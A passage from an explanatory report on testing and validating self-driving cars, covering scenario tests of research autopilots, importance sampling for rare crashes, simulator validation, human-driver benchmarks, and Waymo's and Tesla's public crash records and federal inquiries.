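The tester's choice of instances within each type also matters. *Defining Required and Feasible Test Coverage for Scenario-Based Validation* rules out testing every combination of values, and proposes a way to convert a required test distance into an equivalent number of scenarios. But a fixed set of instances can become less useful after an update. Hauer and colleagues describe a test in which a car changes lanes into a gap and comes too close to another vehicle. A later version keeps larger gaps, so it stays in its lane and passes, but the test no longer shows how it changes lanes. They conclude that developers must build new test cases for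 each version.

### Four autopilots at the point of decision

In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Four End-to-End AI Autopilots*, Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2025) chose their test cases by calculating where a driver must choose between waiting and going. Their method, CCTest (critical configuration testing), places the car being tested before a merge, a lane change, a junction with a yield sign or a junction with traffic lights. Another car approaches at the speed limit, and a vehicle is stopped beyond the junction.

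Suppose the tested car needs 5 seconds to clear the junction and the other car approaches at 10 metres per second. Going is safe only if the other car is at least 50 metres away and the tested car can then stop behind the stationary vehicle. CCTest varies the distances to both vehicles around these limits. In every test, a car with the same brakes and acceleration could drive safely, so a crash is evidence against the autopilot. Every moving vehicle runs the autopilot under test, so no other driving program can cause the crash.

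Li and colleagues ran each of their tests five times on four openly available research autopilots in the CARLA driving simulator. In one merging test, InterFuser, one of the four, started from identical conditions each time, yet its runs included safe merges, a safe wait and two kinds of collision. All four autopilots sometimes failed a test after passing a harder one of the same kind, so a tester can't assume that a car that merges safely into a small gap will manage a larger one.

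The table compares some of the failures with scores on the CARLA Leaderboard, a public benchmark that sends cars along routes with traffic and staged hazards. The scores are for a set of 36 routes called Longest6.

| Autopilot | Leaderboard score | Behaviour in CCTest |
|---|---|---|
| InterFuser | 55.8 | Crashed in merges and lane changes when the decision was close |
| Transfuser | 51.2 | Would not change lanes, even with ample room |
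| LMDrive | 19.5 | Turned right when its route went straight on, sometimes onto the pavement |
| MILE | 19.3 | Would not change lanes, even with ample room |

The two methods' results differed most on crashes in difficult traffic. On the leaderboard, InterFuser, Transfuser and LMDrive had no accidents while merging in ordinary traffic, but CCTest found accidents in merges and at yield-sign junctions for all four systems. Li and colleagues reviewed 104 leaderboard accidents in ordinary traffic and found that other vehicles had caused 25 of them, although the score penalises the tested car for every accident. Transfuser came second overall despite causing the most accidents in ordinary traffic.

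CCTest missed some failures too. InterFuser and MILE nearly always crossed safely when the light had just turned yellow, but extra tests showed that they also drove through steady red lights. They may have done well on yellow because they ignored traffic lights. The leaderboard detected red-light violations, which CCTest was not designed to test for.

Li and colleagues had earlier tested four conventional modular autopilots in the same way and found overall failure rates comparable to those of the end-to-end systems, which had additional faults such as leaving the road. All eight are research or simulator software, and the four end-to-end systems drove at no more than 6.5 metres per second, so the study is weak evidence about commercial taxis. It is better evidence about testing, because it shows that a benchmark score can hide both dangerous driving and good driving. In *Testing Autonomous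 Driving Systems* (2025), Li, Sifakis and colleagues argue more broadly that many test methods fall short in effectiveness or validity. They are promoting their own method, but their examples support the point.

### Making danger more frequent

Scenario tests show whether a car fails, but they don't give its crash rate in traffic. Ordinary simulation can estimate the rate, but spends nearly all its time on uneventful driving. The traffic test that Liu and colleagues proposed, which makes dangerous events more frequent and then corrects for the change, follows the principle of importance sampling:

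    crash rate = average of  I(x) × P(x)/q(x)

Here x is everything that happens in one simulated drive, and I(x) is 1 if the car crashes and 0 if it doesn't. P(x) is the probability of that drive in normal traffic, and q(x) is its probability in the altered traffic.

Suppose another driver cuts in dangerously on one drive in 10,000, and the tested car crashes in 1% of those cases. Normal simulation would produce about one crash in a million drives. If the simulator makes the cut-in happen on half of all drives, the car crashes on about one drive in 200. To correct for the extra cut-ins, each crash counts as 0.0001/0.5, or 0.0002, of a crash. 200,000 such drives would produce about 1,000 crashes, which count as 0.2 of a crash, so the estimated rate is 0.2/200,000, or one in a million.

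*Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, 2023) used a neural network to decide when simulated drivers should do something dangerous. The drivers mostly behaved as in recorded traffic, but at selected moments the network made one of them cut in or brake, with a learned probability. The network learned only from moments when a crash was possible, which is Liu and Feng's remedy for the curse of rarity. In a preliminary experiment, this removed 99.3% of the time steps from training.

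On a simulated two-lane motorway, the tested car crashed once in about 6.3 million normal drives of 400 metres, and once in about 310 altered ones. Estimating the crash rate to within 30% took 190 million normal drives but only about 91,000 altered ones. Crashes were about 20,000 times more frequent in the altered drives, but the number of drives needed fell only by a factor of about 2,100, probably because some crashes counted for much more than others. For a simulated roundabout in Germany, the number needed fell from 8.9 million to about 3,800. Across all their experiments, Feng and colleagues claim a speed-up of between 1,000 and 100,000 times. They also tested a real car on two test tracks, where it reacted to simulated traffic.

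They call the results "unbiased", meaning that the altered traffic gives the same average answer as the normal simulated traffic. The normal simulation can still be wrong. If real drivers cut in twice as often as they do under P, the estimate is half what it should be. If P gives an event zero probability because the recordings never contained it, crashes caused by that event add nothing to the estimate. Faster simulation reduces the random error in an estimate but doesn't correct mistakes in the traffic model.

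### Validating the simulator

A developer can validate a simulator by comparing it with the road at several levels. When a recorded drive is run through the simulator, the simulated sensor readings should be similar to the recorded ones, and the car's perception software should find the same objects in both. A simulated car should need the same distance to brake on wet asphalt as a real one. Simulated traffic should have realistic gaps, speeds and near misses, as well as averages. In the most demanding check, the developer uses the simulator to predict, for example, how often a new software version will brake hard, and then compares the prediction with what happens after release.

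A learned world model needs further checks. It is a neural network that generates the next moment of a scene from the previous moments and the car's action, as Waymo's Simulator does. Engineers can't check its tyre grip by inspecting an equation, as they can in a conventional simulator, and a convincing video of a car on ice doesn't show that the car slides as far as a real one would. A recording of real driving shows the result of only one action. If the driver waited behind the van, the recording can't show what the cyclist would have done had the driver pulled out. Developers can compare the model's predictions for some such cases with test-track experiments using a dummy cyclist, but the dummy won't react like a frightened person.

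A simulator's errors about rare events are the hardest to detect because the developer needs real examples of those events to check it against. Kalra and Paddock calculate that measuring a rate to within 20% takes 96 events. That means 96,000 miles of driving for an event that happens once in 1,000 miles, 96 million miles for one that happens once in a million miles, and 8.8 billion miles for deaths at the human rate. A simulator can therefore be accurate on everything the developer has been able to check and still be wrong about the crashes the developer most needs it for.

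Developers can check parts of a rare event separately. They might measure braking on ice, drivers' reaction times and how a fallen ladder appears on radar, then combine the results in one simulated crash. This is more convincing than trusting a world model to have learned all three from ordinary traffic. The parts may still behave differently together, for instance if road spray hides the ladder.

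### Which human driver to beat

All these results need a standard for comparison. The average human driver is the easiest one to justify from public statistics, but that average includes impaired and inattentive drivers, which lowers the standard. Kalra and Paddock cite figures in which alcohol was involved in 41% of fatal American crashes, distraction in 10% and fatigue in 2.5%. These categories overlap, and involvement doesn't prove cause. If careful driving cut the death rate by 45%, for example, the benchmark would fall to 0.6 deaths per 100 million miles, and the rule of three would require 500 million miles without a death instead of 275 million.

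The case for using the average driver as the benchmark is that automated cars replace all kinds of drivers. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* describes a scenario in which cars only 10% safer than the average human go on sale in 2020, improve to about 90% safer by 2035, and save an estimated 1.1 million American lives by 2070. The argument depends on the cars improving after release and on the first version actually being 10% safer. Proving that 10% gain from data on deaths would take about 51 billion miles of driving.

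An attentive driver is the fairer standard for a taxi passenger whose alternative was a sober professional, and it is closer to Britain's "careful and competent" requirement. Waymo uses a model of an attentive driver, called NIEON, as its reference. In a simulated emergency, testers can compare whether the model driver and Waymo's car crash, and how hard.

Whether an automated car passes a test can depend on which human driver it is compared with. At 50 km/h, a driver who responds after one second and brakes at 7 m/s² stops in about 28 metres. A driver who looks up a second late needs about 42 metres. An automated car that stops in 35 metres does better than the distracted driver but worse than the attentive one.

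A model driver makes the comparison exact, but somebody has to choose its reaction time and how hard it brakes. The comparison also measures only how well the car responds once an emergency has begun. A car could beat the attentive driver every time and still cause more emergencies, for example by pulling out too often around parked vans. Developers therefore also need to compare overall crash rates, using road miles or simulated traffic.

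### Combining the evidence

Road miles, scenario tests and simulation can each supply part of one estimate:

    deaths per mile = Σ ( p × f ) + p₀ × f₀

For each known kind of hazard, p is how often the car encounters it per mile, and f is the chance that an encounter kills someone. The developer can estimate p from road miles and f from scenario tests and simulation. The last term covers hazards that nobody has listed.

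Suppose the car meets a known hazard once in 10,000 miles, and testing shows that one such encounter in 100,000 is fatal. Known hazards then cause 0.1 deaths per 100 million miles. Suppose the fleet has also driven 30 million miles without meeting an unlisted hazard. By the rule of three, unlisted hazards could still turn up once in 10 million miles. If one in ten of those encounters were fatal, they would cause 1 death per 100 million miles, ten times as many as the known hazards and nearly as many as human drivers cause in total. More tests of known hazards would not reduce that figure. More road miles would lower p₀, but nobody can measure f₀ for unidentified hazards.

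Waymo combines several methods in this way, simulating tens of billions of miles and adding expert judgement to the measurements. The rule of three supports the company's view that nothing can replace driverless miles, because hazards that nobody thought of turn up only on the road.

The three kinds of evidence are less independent than they look. Developers often build the scenario catalogue and the simulated traffic from the same road logs. If the car never detects cyclists in silver capes, those cyclists will be missing from its record of near misses, from the catalogue and from the simulator. The car may then appear safe around cyclists in all three. All three also rely on the assumption that next year's traffic will resemble last year's.

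Evidence from outside the company's own systems helps most with these doubts. It includes complaints from the public, as well as insurance claims, which people make after a collision regardless of what the software recorded.

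## What the record on public roads shows

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's robotaxis had driven 271.3 million miles in five American urban areas with nobody at the wheel. They had 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance, and 95% fewer crashes that killed or seriously injured someone, according to Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*. El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026) bases the 82% on rates of 0.67 injury crashes per million miles for Waymo and 3.77 for human drivers. No other American operator has published a driverless record that outsiders can check in the same detail.

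### Which crashes Waymo avoids

Waymo takes its crash data from the reports that NHTSA requires of every operator, and counts crashes regardless of who caused them. Company researchers Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025) described this method in a peer-reviewed paper, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks*, which covered the first 56.7 million miles, up to January 2025. Waymo's rates were significantly lower than the human benchmarks for all injury crashes, for crashes in which an airbag deployed, and for crashes with a suspected serious injury or worse. The largest reduction came from collisions between vehicles at junctions. Junction collisions that injured someone were 96% less common (95% confidence interval 87% to 99%), and those that deployed an airbag were 91% less common (76% to 98%). None of the eleven crash types was significantly more common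 than among human drivers.

Later updates show much the same pattern. In December 2025, after 170.7 million miles, Waymo reported 92% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries, 83% fewer with an airbag deployment and 82% fewer with any injury. By March 2026, after 220.6 million miles, the three figures were 94%, 82% and 82%. The table breaks down the injury crashes in the March update, using Waymo's counts.

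| Type of injury crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles colliding at a junction | 340 | 13 | 96% |
| One vehicle running into the back of another | 139 | 73 | 48% |
| Pedestrian | 81 | 6 | 93% |
| Single vehicle | 60 | 2 | 97% |
| Sideways contact between vehicles | 57 | 11 | 81% |
| Cyclist | 56 | 9 | 84% |
| Motorcyclist | 38 | 6 | 84% |

The reduction in serious crashes is based on very few events. Waymo's March figures imply three such crashes where human drivers would have had 50. With so few crashes, chance alone means the true reduction could be anywhere from about 82% to 99%. The December and June figures also imply about three, so the reduction rose from 92% to 95% because the fleet drove further without adding to the count. Waymo needs a police report to class a crash as serious and marks the case "unknown" if the report hasn't arrived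 by publication, so late reports could raise the newest count. The estimate for all injury crashes is much more precise because it compares about 157 crashes with 864, which puts the reduction between 79% and 85% if the human figure is right.

### The human side of the comparison

Waymo calculates the human crash rate from police records and official mileage for the counties where it operates. It leaves out freeways and vehicles other than passenger cars, and gives more weight to the parts of each city where its own cars drive most. It also scales up the human crash count to account for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that are never reported to the police.

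Without that correction, the human rate to March 2026 would fall from 3.91 injury crashes per million miles to about 2.66, and Waymo's 0.71 would still be 73% lower. Critics can reasonably object to the correction because it is a national estimate, and Waymo acknowledges that under-reporting may differ between cities.

Waymo also supplies its own mileage. Overstating it would make the crash rate look too low, but Waymo would have to claim more than five times its real distance to account for the whole difference. Its crash reports are harder to vouch for. Waymo argues that it is very unlikely to miss an injury crash, because its sensors detect contacts and the law requires a report. Cruise, a rival robotaxi company, was also legally required to report crashes, but it did not fully report a 2023 crash in which one of its cars dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had knocked into its path.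 NHTSA later announced a consent order over the incomplete reporting.

An outside study answers some of these doubts. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, a preprint from the American insurers' road safety institute, IIHS, used a different way of making the two sets of crashes comparable. Instead of adding unreported crashes to the human count, they removed trivial ones from the robotaxi count:

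1. They took 1,692 federal reports from July 2021 to December 2024 and merged duplicates, which left 977 incidents.
2. They excluded incidents off public roads, with a human driving, or that weren't really crashes. Two more had no usable description, and 736 remained.
3. They read each description and asked whether a reasonable person would have told the police, ignoring the cost of the car's sensors. The answer was yes or maybe for 159.
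4. Of these, 64 involved a Waymo with no human driver, over about 50 million miles.

Waymo's cars had 1.28 crashes per million miles, against 4.06 for human drivers in the same areas. That is 68% fewer (ratio 0.32, confidence interval 0.25 to 0.40). Their rate of injury crashes was 81% lower. Waymo's cars ran into the back of another vehicle twice, a rate 91% below that of human drivers. Other drivers ran into the back of a Waymo 13 times, a rate 40% below the human one, but the difference is not statistically clear. Rear-end crashes show the smallest reduction in Waymo's own table, probably because a cautious car can do less about the driver behind it.

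The two analyses agree less well city by city. The table gives injury crashes per million miles, for Waymo and then for people.

| City | Waymo's analysis, to March 2026 | Teoh and colleagues, to 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 0.57 and 2.03 (72% lower) | 0.25 and 1.33 (81% lower) |
| San Francisco | 0.70 and 7.25 (90% lower) | 0.31 and 1.27 (76% lower) |
| Los Angeles | 0.91 and 2.42 (62% lower) | 0.39 and 1.73 (77% lower) |

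The human crash rate Waymo uses for San Francisco is nearly six times the insurers' figure. The correction for unreported crashes accounts for a factor of about 1.5. Much of the rest probably comes from geography, since Teoh and colleagues used the whole urban area, including Oakland, while Waymo gives most weight to the dense streets its taxis use. Waymo's choice suits its service better, but the gap shows how much a headline percentage can depend on the benchmark. For crashes of all severities combined, the insurers' study found Waymo's rate only 35% lower than that of human drivers in San Francisco. Streetsblog USA (2026) suggests that inconsistent police reporting may be partly responsible. In Austin, Waymo did slightly worse than human drivers, but that result is based on two crashes in about half a million miles.

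### Objections that survive the second study

The study still relies on Waymo's mileage, and deciding what a reasonable person would report is subjective. The researchers also couldn't match the roads exactly. Nearly half of Waymo's crashes happened where the speed limit was 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes. Nobody publishes mileage by speed limit, so the researchers couldn't tell how much of Waymo's advantage came from slower roads.

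In 31 of the 64 crashes, the Waymo had no passengers, so fewer people were at risk. If crashes of empty cars had injured people as often as crashes of occupied ones, Waymo would have had roughly 40% more injury crashes, and the reduction would have been about 74% instead of 81%. Teoh and colleagues point out that having fewer people at risk is itself a benefit, unless robotaxis add enough traffic to cancel it.

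Waymo compares itself with all human drivers, and a common complaint is that this average is too easy to beat. Waymo says it uses this comparison to measure its effect on present-day traffic, and that no public mileage data exist for sober drivers or taxi drivers alone. If careful driving cut the human injury rate by 45%, the illustrative figure used earlier for deaths, Waymo's rate would still be about two-thirds below that of careful drivers, although nobody has measured the careful drivers' rate in these cities.

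Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) reports another criticism, that comparing cars full of expensive sensors with an average fleet that includes old cars mainly shows that automatic emergency braking works. Waymo points to a study with the insurer Swiss Re that compares its insurance claims with those of people driving the newest cars. The table of crash types also counts against the criticism, because emergency braking mostly stops a car from hitting something ahead of it, and Waymo's largest reduction is at junctions, where much of the danger comes from the side. But if fast sensors and good brakes explain part of the record, that part has little to do with what the car learned from human drivers.

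The evidence is still weakest on deaths. In the insurers' data, human-driven vehicles were involved in fatal crashes 4,895 times in 222 billion miles, or about once every 45 million miles. Waymo had no fatal crashes in its 50 million miles, but a fleet with the human rate would have had a one-in-three chance of the same result. Over 271 million miles, such a fleet would expect about six fatal crashes and would have two or fewer about 6% of the time, so Waymo could claim a statistically clear improvement only if it had one or none. The company doesn't yet report fatal crashes separately because it considers its mileage too small.

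### Red lights, school buses and a child

A fleet can have an excellent crash rate and still regularly break the law. Suppose a fleet runs a red light once every 500,000 miles, and one in 50 of those violations causes an injury crash. Over 271 million miles, it would run about 540 red lights and cause 11 injury crashes, or 0.04 per million miles. Those crashes would account for only 6% of Waymo's rate of 0.67. Infobae cites Koopman's warning that aggregate safety dashboards can serve as public relations by playing down edge cases, traffic jams and minor incidents.

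CNN reported in 2026 that Waymo's cars had run red lights and driven into oncoming traffic. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration investigated them for passing stopped school buses, and Waymo recalled its software. The National Transportation Safety Board has opened an inquiry into a crash in which a Waymo car hit a nine-year-old in a school zone, causing minor injuries.

These probably have different causes, not just missing data. Traffic lights are among the most common things a car encounters in a city, so a car that runs an ordinary red light was almost certainly trained on many examples of stopping at one. It may have misread the signal or followed a car in the next lane. A coverage gap is more plausible if the light was temporary, partly hidden or angled towards another road.

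Driving into the oncoming lane is harder to classify, because it is sometimes the correct manoeuvre. A policy that has learned to cross the centre line to pass a parked van may also cross it to pass queuing traffic, or when roadworks have changed which side is open. The recordings may contain many crossings and queues but too few of the ambiguous cases between the two.

School buses seem to be another of the exceptions discussed earlier, like the worker holding a stop sign. A stopped bus resembles the other stationary vehicles that a policy has learned to go round, but its lights and extended sign forbid passing. American cities have many school buses, so a shortage of examples seems unlikely, though examples with the sign out may be much scarcer. The school district's failed attempt to help the cars learn also suggests that more recordings may not be enough. The cause could be how the car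 perceives the sign, how training weights those examples, or an instruction from remote staff.

The crash in which a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian is the clearest candidate for a gap in coverage. Few drivers have had another vehicle throw someone under their car, and even fewer have had it happen while a camera was recording for a training set. That single crash helped to end the company's driverless service within weeks, an effect that no average crash rate could have had.

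Only people with access to the training data can settle these questions. They could count similar scenes (the n in the coverage formula), replay the event with the signal or the neighbouring cars changed, and check whether the fault returns after retraining. If the count is high and changing an irrelevant car alters the decision, the fault is causal confusion.

### Tesla's supervised miles

Tesla publishes the average distance its customers drive between collisions with the supervised system engaged, and sets it beside figures for other driving. The comparison describes the software and the person watching it together. As a rough model, let f be the rate at which the software would crash if left alone and h the share of those crashes that the driver prevents. Then

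    observed crash rate = f × (1 − h)

Suppose a car's software would crash every 50,000 miles on its own, and a human driver catches 99% of its mistakes. The car then crashes once every 5 million miles, the same rate as a car whose software would crash every 2.5 million miles and whose driver catches half the mistakes. The first car would be far too dangerous without a driver, but the published figure is the same for both. This calculation also leaves out crashes that the driver causes by taking over badly.

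Crash rates can also mislead when the software is used on different roads from those driven without it. Suppose that cars crash 0.5 times per million miles on motorways and twice per million in cities, whether the software is on or off. If 80% of the supervised miles are on motorways, against 40% of other miles, the average is 0.8 crashes per million supervised miles and 1.4 per million other miles. The rate is 43% lower with the software on, even though the software prevents no crashes. Drivers also choose when to switch it on, and may leave it off in heavy rain or on a street where it has frightened them before. A fair comparison also has to allow for Tesla's cars being newer than the average car, and count the same kinds of crash on both sides.

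A fair study would compare similar drivers in the same model of car on the same roads, with and without the software. That would measure the benefit of the supervised product but not f, because measuring f requires knowing what would have happened each time if the driver had not intervened.

### Tesla's driverless miles

Most of this difficulty disappears when nobody is ready to take over. Tesla claims 10 million autonomous miles for its robotaxis, though some of them may have been supervised. If all of them were driverless, they would be enough to detect a large difference from human drivers in injury crashes, in either direction. Waymo's human benchmark for Austin is 3.35 injury crashes per million miles, or about 34 over that distance. Ten million miles is far too few to compare death rates.

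So the comparison is limited more by what operators disclose than by how many miles they have driven. Federal rules require operators to report crashes but not mileage. In *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), IIHS says it could calculate a crash rate only for Waymo, because other companies don't volunteer their driverless mileage. Its president, David Harkey, said the present system "isn't good enough to allow continuous monitoring of a large-scale expansion." Teoh and colleagues want operators to report miles by month and location, with supervised and driverless miles reported separately.

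### The federal inquiries into Tesla

NHTSA has examined both kinds of Tesla system, and the inquiries concern quite different things.

| Inquiry | System | Subject | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| PE25012 | Supervised | Running red lights and driving on the wrong side | Preliminary evaluation |
| Visibility inquiry | Supervised | Driving when the cameras see poorly | Upgraded in March 2026 |
| AQ26002 | Driverless Cybercab | Certification to federal standards | Audit opened 3 September 2026 |
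| DP26010 | Driverless robotaxis | Speeding in school zones | Petition opened 9 October 2026 |

NHTSA can open or upgrade an investigation without having found a defect. In a preliminary evaluation, it gathers reports and decides whether a problem deserves closer study. If so, it upgrades the investigation to an engineering analysis, which may end in a recall or in no action.

NHTSA (2026) opened its Cybercab audit on the day Tesla began commercial service with the vehicle in Austin. The agency is examining how Tesla certified a car with no steering wheel, pedals or mirrors, not how the car drives. It will consider how far Tesla relied on its own judgment that certain standards don't apply to such a car.

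The school-zone case does concern driving, but the evidence is thin. A member of the public petitioned for an investigation and supplied links to three videos. In its summary, NHTSA (2026) lists no crashes or injuries and estimates that about 1,000 vehicles are affected. At the time of the summary, the agency had not decided whether to grant the petition.

Speeding past a school could well be a habit copied from human drivers, but it could equally be a failure to read a sign that applies only at certain hours, or to detect that school is in session. Red-light violations can also have either kind of cause. A policy that had copied human drivers would tend to break the law where they do, by entering just after the light changes or rolling through a right turn. Few drivers demonstrate setting off from a standstill in the middle of a long red phase, so a policy that does this more likely misread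 the signal or responded to a cue from the next lane.

An investigator with access to the software could test this by keeping the simulated scene fixed and varying only how long the light has been red. If violations cluster in the first second of red, as they do in the training data, the policy is probably copying human drivers. If they depend on whether the neighbouring car moves, the policy has learned to respond to the wrong signal. With the supervised system, the investigator must also check whether the driver was pressing the accelerator.

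In poor visibility, the first question is whether the sensors can detect a hazard, and only then whether the policy has learned the right response by imitation. A policy can't brake for a pedestrian hidden from its cameras by glare, however well its demonstrators drove. Demonstrations could even make matters worse if the drivers could see things through the windscreen that the cameras missed.

### What a fleet's record says about imitation

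The formula for supervised cars also applies to Waymo. Here f is the rate at which the learned Driver's own paths would cause a crash, and h is the share of those crashes that the onboard validation layer and other safeguards prevent. Waymo publishes only the resulting crash rate, so readers can't tell whether the Driver proposes dangerous paths very rarely, or proposes them fairly often and the validation layer blocks nearly all of them.

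Waymo's record belongs to a whole system, including lidar, radar, detailed maps, a restricted service area and remote assistance. Even the Waymo Driver learned from more than human demonstrations. Passengers have no reason to mind whether their safety comes from the learned driving or the safeguards, because they ride with both. But the record does not prove that imitation is safe, and a company that trained a camera-only policy by behaviour cloning could claim almost none of it as evidence for its own car.

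Waymo could narrow the uncertainty by publishing how often the layer rejects a path and what simulation predicts would have happened if the car had followed it. It could also run the Driver in simulation without the layer, or without lidar, and report how much worse it drives. A long driverless record from Tesla would be more direct evidence about learning, since its system seems to depend less on separate safeguards. A similar record from Wayve would be too, but its London cars still have safety drivers.

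Waymo's record limits how much harm gaps in its data can have caused. Its cars had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles in these five urban areas, and that rate includes any crashes caused by hazards missing from the data. At this scale, the long tail has therefore not made driverless taxis more dangerous than human drivers there, at least for injuries in general. The limit is much looser for deaths, and it applies only where the cars have driven. El Español reports that Waymo plans to reach Madrid in 2027 and Toronto in 2028. None of the cities in its record gets significant snow, so those 271 million miles contain almost no evidence about driving in Toronto in January.
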